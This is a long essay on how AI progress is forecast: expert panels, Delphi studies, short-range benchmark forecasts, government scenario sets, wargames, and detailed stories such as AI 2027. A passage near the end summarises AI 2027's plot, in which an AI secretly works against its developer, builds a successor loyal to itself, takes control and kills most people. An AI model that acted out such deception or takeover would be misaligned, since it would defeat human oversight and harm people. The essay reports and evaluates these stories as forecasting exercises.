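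The institute itself misreported the answers to another question about the panel's opinions. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would choose each one as the closest to reality in December 2030. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and readers objected that a predicted share of the panel is not the probability of that outcome.

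Two imaginary panelists, Ana and Ben, could both reasonably answer "23%" while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. Ana is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid regardless. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist will agree on it, and that otherwise nobody will choose it. Panelists also only have to pick the closest of the three scenarios, so they could choose the rapid one even if many of its details were wrong. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report in November 2025 to describe the figure as a predicted share of panelists.

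Panelists' expectations of AI's impact changed little over nine months in which AI repeatedly beat the panel's forecasts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Around three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Such a small change may be reasonable, since high benchmark scores don't necessarily mean a larger effect on society.

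The next wave, in May and June 2026, covered harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction, but they were slightly more pessimistic than experts about these smaller disasters.

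Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, so someone who correctly expected governments to start restricting AI soon may still lose points on this question. Precise wording makes scoring possible, but sometimes it also means the score doesn't measure what people wanted to know.

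### Delphi

The panelists answer separately, whereas people in the 2022 tournament argued with one another. The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, is a compromise between the two. Experts answer anonymously and give their reasons. The organizers send everyone a summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

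Suppose four experts expect some capability by 2030 and a fifth says 2045, arguing that the necessary training data doesn't exist. In a meeting, the fifth might keep quiet if one of the others is famous. In a Delphi study, everyone reads the argument about data without knowing who made it. Some may then move their dates later, or someone may explain where the data could come from, and the fifth may move earlier. Anonymity should reduce the fear of looking foolish that Yudkowsky described. But people may also move toward the group's answer just to conform, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the answer is right.

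Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used Delphi to plan research on AI forecasting. They asked experts which questions and methods the field should prioritize, and published the results as a research agenda in 2021. One of the highest priorities was how to check forecasts before all of their outcomes are known. Delphi suits questions about research priorities because they have no numerical answer to look up later, and the experts' arguments are more useful than their average answer.

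IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a newer study that used Delphi to estimate probabilities. MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They also judged who was most exposed to the risks and who was responsible for addressing them, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains.

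These experts were far more alarmed than the standing panel. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks are surely not independent, and the true figure could be much lower. Still, the standing panel gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 of an event that had to cause only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The MIT definition includes harm to democracy and privacy, which could explain part of the difference. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks may also worry about them more than most, and considering 24 risks one at a time may make each seem more likely. Feedback between rounds can't correct a bias that the whole group shares. The study's forecasts run to 2030, so nobody can score them yet.

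### Forecasts for one year

Forecasters can learn much faster from short-range questions. At the end of 2024, a project called AI Digest opened a survey about where AI would be a year later. It attracted 421 people, mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. They were a self-selected group, fairly junior, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

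| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
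| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's benchmark forecasts were good, and much better than the tournament's. However, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. People who answered after the announcement had much less left to predict.

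Forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench score. Some reasoned that companies tune their models to that benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these were good arguments and can't fully explain why the score stopped at about 81%. Forecasters underestimated the Cybench score, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

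The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which grew almost fivefold when many forecasters expected it to double or triple. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. The old figure explains less than a quarter of the error, because even tripling the correct one gives only $19.2 billion. But the same forecasters expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did.

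They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Forecasts like these are often scored with the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The three medians score (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time. Two of them leaned the right way, but the 30% forecast was far enough off to make the overall score poor. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting ability.

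Todd's October 2026 review of forecasts includes more underestimates. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most people on the standing panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Company leaders did best in Todd's ranking, though he suggests allowing six to 18 months for anything they said would happen within six months.

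Todd is a member of the panel and chose which forecasts to review, including his own, so this isn't an independent audit. But he admits to clear misses, and anyone can check the numbers. Of his formal forecasts, three fell within the ranges he had given and two were much too low.

His account of his own mistakes is more useful than the ranking. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted results halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged small gains at low scores. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just gained two points may soon gain ten. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both errors.

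Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far. Someone who made every AI forecast more aggressive because of the benchmark results would have got output and employment wrong.

### From one year to thirty

Experts have done better than superforecasters on AI benchmarks, at least in forecasts made before ChatGPT. It's less clear that they still do. In spring 2026 the superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both eight-hour software tasks and AGI. The superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes.

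There is only poor evidence that the forecasters with the best short-range scores should also be trusted about 2050. The 2022 tournament found no link between accuracy and views about extinction. In the AI Digest survey, people with later dates for HLMI were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third among the 421, had moved her own median date for transformative AI ten years closer between 2020 and 2022.

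One reason is that long-range forecasts depend on beliefs that benchmarks don't test. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who in early 2025 expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress toward AGI, so they could both correctly predict the same score on the FrontierMath benchmark without learning anything about who is right about AGI. The chance of extinction also depends on factors such as what a powerful AI would try to do and how governments would respond.

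The lack of a link is also weak evidence, because only some of the tournament's 38 resolved questions were about AI, and their results were closely related. A modest connection between short-range and long-range skill could exist without showing up in these results.

Another way to test long-range forecasts, without waiting until 2050, is to look at how they change. Forecasters who use all their information well can't predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they would make it now. The researchers' date for HLMI has moved earlier in each survey since 2016, by one, 13 and five years. This hints that they have been slow to take in the news about AI, although there are only three revisions, and the last two come from a period when AI surprised most people. A reader might reasonably expect the next survey to give a date before 2042, but how much earlier is a guess,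 and the record on benchmarks can't be used to estimate it.

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2027, which is the first date that could show their forecast to be badly wrong. If HLMI isn't feasible by then, that will be only weak evidence that they forecast well, because almost every other forecaster would also have been right, including those who think HLMI is impossible.

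## How do planners use sets of scenarios and role-playing games?

Planners can test a plan against a set of scenarios without knowing when a technology will arrive. Herman Kahn made scenarios famous in the 1950s at RAND, a research organization that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. He wrote out ways a war between nuclear powers might begin and unfold, because there had been no such war to study.

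The oil company Shell brought the method into business. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his fellow planners noticed that some oil exporters already earned more than they could usefully spend and so had little reason to keep raising production. In 1972 the planners showed Shell's managers futures in which oil became scarce and expensive. They also argued that oil would stay plentiful and cheap, as usually forecast, only if several unlikely things happened at once. In October 1973, Arab exporters cut supplies during a war with Israel, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. The planners had foreseen the pressure on prices, but not the war or the embargo, and they had expected trouble somewhat later. People often credit the scenarios with Shell's success in the following years, but much of that account comes from Shell's own planners, and nobody knows how the company would have done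 without the scenarios.

### Building a set of scenarios

Suppose a health ministry wants to train fewer radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, because it expects AI to do much of their work. Training takes years, so the ministry looks ten years ahead.

The ministry first lists the forces that could matter: the aging population, the accuracy and price of AI, patients' trust, and the law on who must approve a scan report. It then looks for the two that are both important and highly uncertain. Aging is important but fairly predictable, so it goes into every scenario. The price of AI is uncertain but probably small next to a doctor's salary. The ministry settles on whether AI will be good enough to read most scans by itself and whether the law will still require a doctor to approve every report.

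Combining the possible answers to the two questions gives four futures. In each, the country needs 15 million scans a year, and a radiologist without AI can read 10,000. The ministry expects to have 900 radiologists if it cuts training and 1,300 if it doesn't.

| Future | Radiologists needed | With the cut | Without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI reads 80% of scans alone | 300 | 600 too many | 1,000 too many |
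| Strong AI doubles doctors' speed, but they approve every report | 750 | 150 too many | 550 too many |
| Weak AI reads only the simplest 20% alone | 1,200 | 300 too few | 100 too many |
| Weak AI gives no useful help, and doctors read everything | 1,500 | 600 too few | 200 too few |

Cutting training places causes a shortage of radiologists whenever AI is weak, regardless of the law. The ministry therefore learns that it should worry more about AI's ability than about the law. It might also look for a better plan, such as keeping the training places but teaching every radiologist a second skill, so that any surplus doctors have other work.

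The ministry can't decide on the cut from the table alone, because the right choice also depends on how likely strong AI is. If being one radiologist short does twice as much harm as having one too many, and both versions of the law are equally likely, the cut is the better choice only if the chance of strong AI is above about 62%.

Horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change, helps planners list the forces in the first step. Analysts regularly check research papers, patents, new laws and company announcements, including some from outside their own field. The ministry's analysts might notice that another country has let AI report on healthy chest X-rays without a doctor. One case proves little, but it could be a reason to add the law to the list of forces.

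Backcasting begins with a future that people want and works back to the present. If the ministry wants every patient to get scan results within a day by 2036, hospitals might need compatible computer systems by 2033, which means agreeing on a technical standard by 2030 and starting negotiations now. In its guidance, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) recommends separating the steps that the government controls from those it can only influence.

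### Scenario sets for AI

Two questions leave out a lot, but every extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations. GO-Science used five questions for its first set of scenarios, which it built quickly in 2023 for a summit on AI safety. The questions covered AI's capability, who has access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate, which gave 32 combinations. The team compared the possible outcomes with one another and eliminated implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

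GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) draws on consultations with more than 70 people from industry, universities and government. The team assumed that the UK government would introduce no new policies, so that officials could add their own and see what changed. It also left out any largely favorable future, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action.

In June 2026 the office published an updated set. It made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, and revised every scenario:

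| 2023 scenario | What happens | Closest 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | AI improves slowly and investors lose interest | Slow Burn | Companies find new uses for AI even though progress slows |
| AI "Wild West" | Many groups run moderately capable AI, some for crime | Open Frontier | Capability score falls from 3 to 1 out of 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs and the public objects | Transformation Economy | Use rises from 3 to 5 |
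| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very capable AI spreads before anyone can fully test it | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful, freely available AI causes accidents and misuse | Partly merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth, an economic boom in which people still oversee most AI work, takes its place |

Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in the workshops for the new set of scenarios. Sixteen outside experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle, reviewed the work or gave advice.

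The OECD based its four futures on one variable, the speed of AI progress. It scored each future on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, and added eight variations. In "Forgetful AI," for example, rapid progress continues but AI still can't learn well from experience. The OECD interviewed or sought reviews from experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and nine national delegations contributed. Many of the experts had little confidence in their ability to predict AI progress, and the OECD gave no probabilities.

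The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a third set of scenarios, *The future of AI*, in 2025. The five scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. They range from "Plateau," in which AI runs into technical limits, to an intelligence explosion. Each has two endings. In one ending of "Plateau," people get used to cheap, modest AI, while in the other, freely available models cause a wave of cybercrime.

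To choose these scenarios, CFG's team reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The questions give 512 combinations of answers, and ruling out a particular pair of answers to two of them removes a quarter of the combinations. CFG ruled out an all-out AI race between the US and China without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not see AI as urgent enough. This is debatable, since governments can race toward a technology long before it works. The team also left out futures in which powerful free models cause no large-scale misuse, which it considered less useful to policymakers but not unlikely. The share of bad endings in such a set therefore doesn't show how likely a bad future is.

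### Did the scenarios change any decisions?

GO-Science reports that officials across the UK government have used its scenarios widely. Its most detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the 2026 set to test its strategies. The department's team interviewed doctors, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, then used their answers to revise the scenarios. The published account doesn't mention any policy that changed as a result.

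The department also kept only the three futures with highly capable AI. It reasoned that the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That may be right, but the department can't use those three futures to test whether its plans would still work if AI turned out less capable than expected, which is the risk in the radiologist example.

The other sets have had less direct influence. The OECD's scenarios contributed to Bengio and colleagues' review of AI safety for governments. In Canada, the think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, hosted a full-day scenario exercise in the spring of 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start preparing immediately for the most challenging futures. This is a recommendation, not a government decision, and the report calls its findings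 preliminary.

### Comparing the scenarios with events

Most of these scenarios run to 2030, but some already look wrong. In CFG's "Plateau," progress has leveled off by late 2026 and the largest models still struggle to plan. In fact, AI solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics that autumn. The OECD's slowest scenario puts AI in 2030 at roughly its October 2025 level, which AI passed within a year. Even the two slow scenarios that GO-Science published in June 2026 may be too slow. In both, AI in 2030 still has trouble producing new insights, and AI that far outperforms experts at mathematics appears only in the faster scenarios. But mathematical work is unusually easy to check, so the slow scenarios could still be right about open-ended work.

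The 2023 set also left out intermediate levels of access to AI. All five futures score either 1 or 5 on its five-point scale, meaning that either a few companies control the best AI or almost anyone can get it. By 2026 developers still controlled the leading models, but Chinese companies were giving away very capable ones. Extreme futures are useful for stress-testing a plan, but a plan can pass at both extremes and still fail in between. A rule that restricts a few large companies might work if nobody else has good AI, and if the best AI is free, everyone might see that the rule is pointless. In the mixed case, officials could keep the rule for years without noticing how much it fails to cover.

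GO-Science may have lost a useful scenario when it revised the set. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" combined the highest capability score with a low score for use. No 2026 scenario has that combination, although GO-Science acknowledges that it is possible. The combination also fairly describes 2026, when AI can do remarkable things but only about a quarter of UK firms use it, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms do.

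A set of scenarios is better judged by whether it made planners take seriously something they would otherwise have ignored, not just by whether one of its futures comes true. The OECD's four scenarios range from no progress at all to AI that surpasses people at most things, so almost any outcome will resemble one of them. Shell's scenarios probably did change what planners took seriously, since most of the oil industry was expecting cheap oil. It is hard to tell whether the AI scenarios did, because nobody seems to have recorded what officials expected before reading them.

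### Role-playing games

Unlike a set of scenarios, a role-playing game has other players who react to what a planner does. If the American team restricts chip exports, for example, the Chinese team can retaliate, make an offer or try to steal the technology.

Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running games about AI. It began in 2018 as a loose exercise, and its designers gave it firmer rules in 2019. Teams play the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to develop radically transformative AI. In each round, which represents a few years, the teams choose which technologies to pursue and policies to adopt, and they can negotiate with one another. Facilitators then work out what happens, partly by rolling dice.

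After 43 games, the facilitators reported that racing made the simulated world less stable and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation between countries. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

RAND's "Day After AGI" games are shorter and aimed at officials. Players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security advisor and leads the discussion. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), each game presents an immediate crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. The players have to work out what it means and recommend what the government should do.

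Each game takes about two hours. In October 2025, RAND's Girven counted 52 games across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out to about 13 people per game. RAND has since run hundreds, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants, including senior officials. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, and it causes a pandemic. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a different scenario four times, in which a committee has to respond to a robot insurgency. They describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*.

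These games are weak evidence about how a real crisis would go. The designers decide how fast AI improves, how many resources safety requires and how likely an accident is, so a game in which races end badly may only reflect its designers' beliefs. The players have no voters, shareholders or soldiers to answer to. They also know the game will end that afternoon, so they risk little by making a reckless move.

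The sample is also smaller than the number of participants suggests. The 119 people in the virus scenario produced only ten outcomes, because everyone in a game shares the same result. Suppose cooperation failed in eight of the ten. Even if the games were a random sample of real crises, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. They aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

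A game is much better at exposing gaps in a plan. For example, the players might decide to shut down a data center and then discover that nobody at the table knows who has the legal power to order it. One game is enough to reveal this gap, even if the crisis was unrealistic in other ways. The gap concerns the real government, so an official can check it the next morning.

A game can expose a gap in preparations, but someone still has to fix it. In 2016 the UK government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the official report concluded that the country's preparations were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived just over three years later, the government had not carried out all of the report's recommendations. RAND's count of games and hours measures effort, and it would be more useful to know how many of the gaps exposed by those games have since been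 closed.

### Does scenario work improve decisions?

Researchers have rarely tested whether using scenarios leads people to make better decisions. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed a decade of computing papers that use scenarios to explore new technologies. They started with 555 records and kept 59 papers, 21 of them mainly about AI. The number of papers rose from about two a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024. The papers used scenarios for five purposes, including learning what people need from a technology, anticipating threats and encouraging ethical reflection, but none of the five was to check whether people went on to make better decisions. The review covers only one publisher's digital library and one related conference, so it may have missed such tests in management or public policy.

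Evidence about government is thin as well. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) cites a study which found that foresight exercises influenced research priorities in several European countries but had little effect on regulation. It also mentions a link between foresight and more effective innovation policy in OECD countries. This summary is secondhand, and the link could easily have another explanation, since well-organized governments may be more likely both to use foresight and to make good policy.

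Some experiments have tested how scenarios affect people's judgment, with mixed results. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterward, their probabilities for outcomes that couldn't all happen added up to well over 100%, and their forecasts became less accurate. The same could happen with AI. An official might start by giving slow, steady and rapid progress chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. After reading a convincing story about each, the official might raise these to 55%, 45% and 40%, which add up to 140%. Requiring the answers to add up to 100% would correct the total, but the most convincing story could still influence how the official divides it.

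Field experiments on long-range investment by Phadnis and colleagues (2015) were more encouraging. Using several scenarios didn't make experts in freight transport less confident overall, but it did make them more likely to favor flexible investments, which is roughly what supporters of scenario planning hope for. It is harder to say whether flexibility was the better choice, because it costs money and the investments would last for decades.

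Sarma and colleagues also claim that preparing for the hardest scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones. This is plausible for emergencies, since a hospital that can cope with a severe pandemic can probably cope with a mild one. It is less convincing when opposite futures call for opposite actions. For example, a ministry that trains enough radiologists for the worst shortage will have far too many if AI turns out to be strong.

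Better tests of scenarios are possible. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people discussed the possible effects of an AI product, some with help from AI and some without. The help improved the results for a chatbot companion but not for a system that allocates kidneys. The study tested AI assistance, but a government could use a similar design for scenarios. It could ask several teams to write the same policy, with half using scenarios and half spending the same time in ordinary discussion, and have independent judges look for weaknesses in the policies. A few years later, it could check which policies had held up better.

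Until somebody does this, the case for scenario work depends partly on how much staff time it takes. A RAND game takes about a dozen people and two hours, so it may be worthwhile even if only one game in 20 leads someone to fix a serious gap. A project that occupies a department for months needs a better justification, and its organizers should at least be able to name a decision that it changed.

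## What can one detailed story of the future show?

Planners who use a set of scenarios avoid committing to any one of them. Some AI forecasters instead write a single future in great detail, with dates, budgets and a plot. This looks like a poor way to predict the future. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Ten more steps of the same kind reduce it to about 1%.

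People often judge a story more likely when it has more details, because details make it easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, although a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts.

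In Philip Tetlock's scenario experiments, experts gave probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The excess was largest among "foxes," experts who draw on many ideas and who usually forecast better than "hedgehogs," who explain most things with one big theory. Foxes could think of a way for almost anything to happen. A vivid story may therefore mislead people with otherwise good judgment. A sensible precaution is to write down an estimate before reading the story and change it afterward only for a reason one can state.

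Detail also has advantages. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and has written two well-known stories of this kind, discussed these advantages with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He agrees that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims. But writing out every step sometimes shows him that a possibility he had dismissed makes sense, or that one he had believed has flaws he can't fix. Two people who argue about a "fast takeoff" may also discover that they mean different things once each describes what would happen in a given year. Other people can also check a story that includes numbers and dates.

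### A story from 2021

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending first and arranging events to reach it, as most authors do.

| In the story | In reality |
|---|---|
| By 2024 the US and China are fighting over chips, with export controls | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
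| In 2024 the chip shortage eases as new factories open | The shortage got worse |
| In 2024 the hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Use kept growing quickly |
| In 2025 developers care less about bigger models than about running them longer before they answer | Largely correct |
| In 2025 AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | It did so in late 2022 |
| In 2026 AI assistants do serious paid work | Correct |
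| In 2026 hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | More than a billion do |
| In 2026 AI has not yet accelerated world economic growth | Correct so far |
| By 2026 the internet has split into territories, each with its own AI censorship and propaganda | This mostly didn't happen |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed" on propaganda. In the story, political campaigns and governments train AI to change people's opinions, and most people end up confined to the territory of the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party or Vladimir Putin. He suspects he gave too much weight to the politics of 2021, when many technology companies openly leaned left and conservatives seemed likely to build a separate internet in response. He is unsure how large the error is, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results, which makes the prediction hard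 to score even though it has a date.

He was also wrong about how AI agents would be developed. In the story, developers train language models on games, starting with Diplomacy, but real developers used mathematics, coding and web research problems. He told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic on the business side, since processing video is very expensive and an AI that plays video games with its users wouldn't bring in much money. If he had predicted only "useful agents by 2026", he would have been right, and readers wouldn't have seen that he was wrong about how the agents would be developed.

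*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outsider's review, scored 35 predictions from the story for 2022 to 2024. Of these, 19 were fully correct, nine were partly correct or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that were fully correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The technical predictions seemed more accurate than those about society.

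This is a good record for something written in 2021, but the scoring was rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and counted statements as vague as "the hype is building." Nobody knows how an ordinary well-informed person would have scored on the same list. Kokotajlo fairly replies that critics should produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that did better. However, people still read his story partly because it did well, and they have forgotten most of the other predictions from that year, so its success is weaker evidence of skill than if someone had picked him out in advance.

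The story also stops just before the events that would matter most. It covers chatbots and agents, but AI takes over the world only in Kokotajlo's unfinished draft for 2027, as he explained in a later comment. He found that part difficult and confusing to write, so he published the rest first and never finished it.

### How the forecasters wrote *AI 2027*

The next story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025 and did include a takeover. Eli Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, and Thomas Larsen joined him and Kokotajlo later that year. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Romeo Dean worked on the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it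 more engaging.

The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its best models in February 2027. By March, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. By September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and secretly works against the company. Staff find signs of this and describe them in a memo, which someone leaks to the press in October. A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to slow down, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind.

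In the "race" ending, the committee lets development continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to itself, AI systems gradually gain control of the economy and the military, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, which works, and humans remain in control.

In a podcast interview, Filan's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wrote two endings partly because they wanted to know what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. They wrote the race ending first because they thought it was more plausible. They then tried for a while to write a good ending in which aligning AI takes much longer than a few months, but couldn't find a realistic way for governments to allow that much time. In the slowdown ending they settled for, the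 people in charge have only a few months to test their new design and can't be sure it is safe. The failed drafts are a good example of what a detailed story can reveal. Writing out a slowdown month by month requires deciding what China does in response, which can expose problems that are easy to miss in a general plan to slow down and solve alignment.

The forecasters also had to decide how surprising to make the story. Lifland pointed out that choosing the most likely event every time produces a world that is too calm. If a major shock has a 3% chance of happening each month, then in any given month it is more likely that no shock happens. But over three years there is a 67% chance of at least one (1 − 0.97³⁶). He thinks the story probably should have included more shocks.

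### What they claimed about 2027

The forecasters called the story their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy, but they also called it one of many possible futures. They thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but their median estimates were later. For example, suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, and less to each year after that. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 70% chance that AGI arrives later, so the median is later too.

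Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began and 2028 by the time they published, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the same post, Alexander calls the story faster than about 80% of the possibilities he considers. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The forecasters thought the progress they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. Some details were much less likely than the date. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals the AI develops a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

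Many readers missed these qualifications, and in November 2025 the forecasters added a note to the website to prevent misunderstandings. The title probably contributed to the confusion. Even Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), which discusses the forecasters' later revisions, calls 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment."

### Grading a story by its speed

A story this detailed is certain to be wrong, so asking whether it came true is not much use. The forecasters ask instead how fast reality is moving compared with the story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes their method:

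1. Write a detailed account of the future.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are going in roughly the same direction. If they are, estimate their speed relative to the story.
4. Move the rest of the forecast earlier or later to match.

For example, the leading company in the story reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value around October, about six months after publication. On this measure alone, events moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

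The method also avoids the common mistake of assuming that a delay will stay the same length. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that reality was only about one month behind the story, because almost everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. But events had taken six months to cover the story's first five, a pace of 83%, and at that rate the delay would grow to more than six months by the end of 2027.

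In early 2026, the AI Futures Project found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and when they adjusted for this, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

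Some of the individual results were much better than others:

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | About October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

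The prediction for the coding benchmark was clearly wrong, since the score started at 72% and barely moved. Most of the descriptive predictions were about right. For instance, computer-using assistants struggled to attract users, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers.

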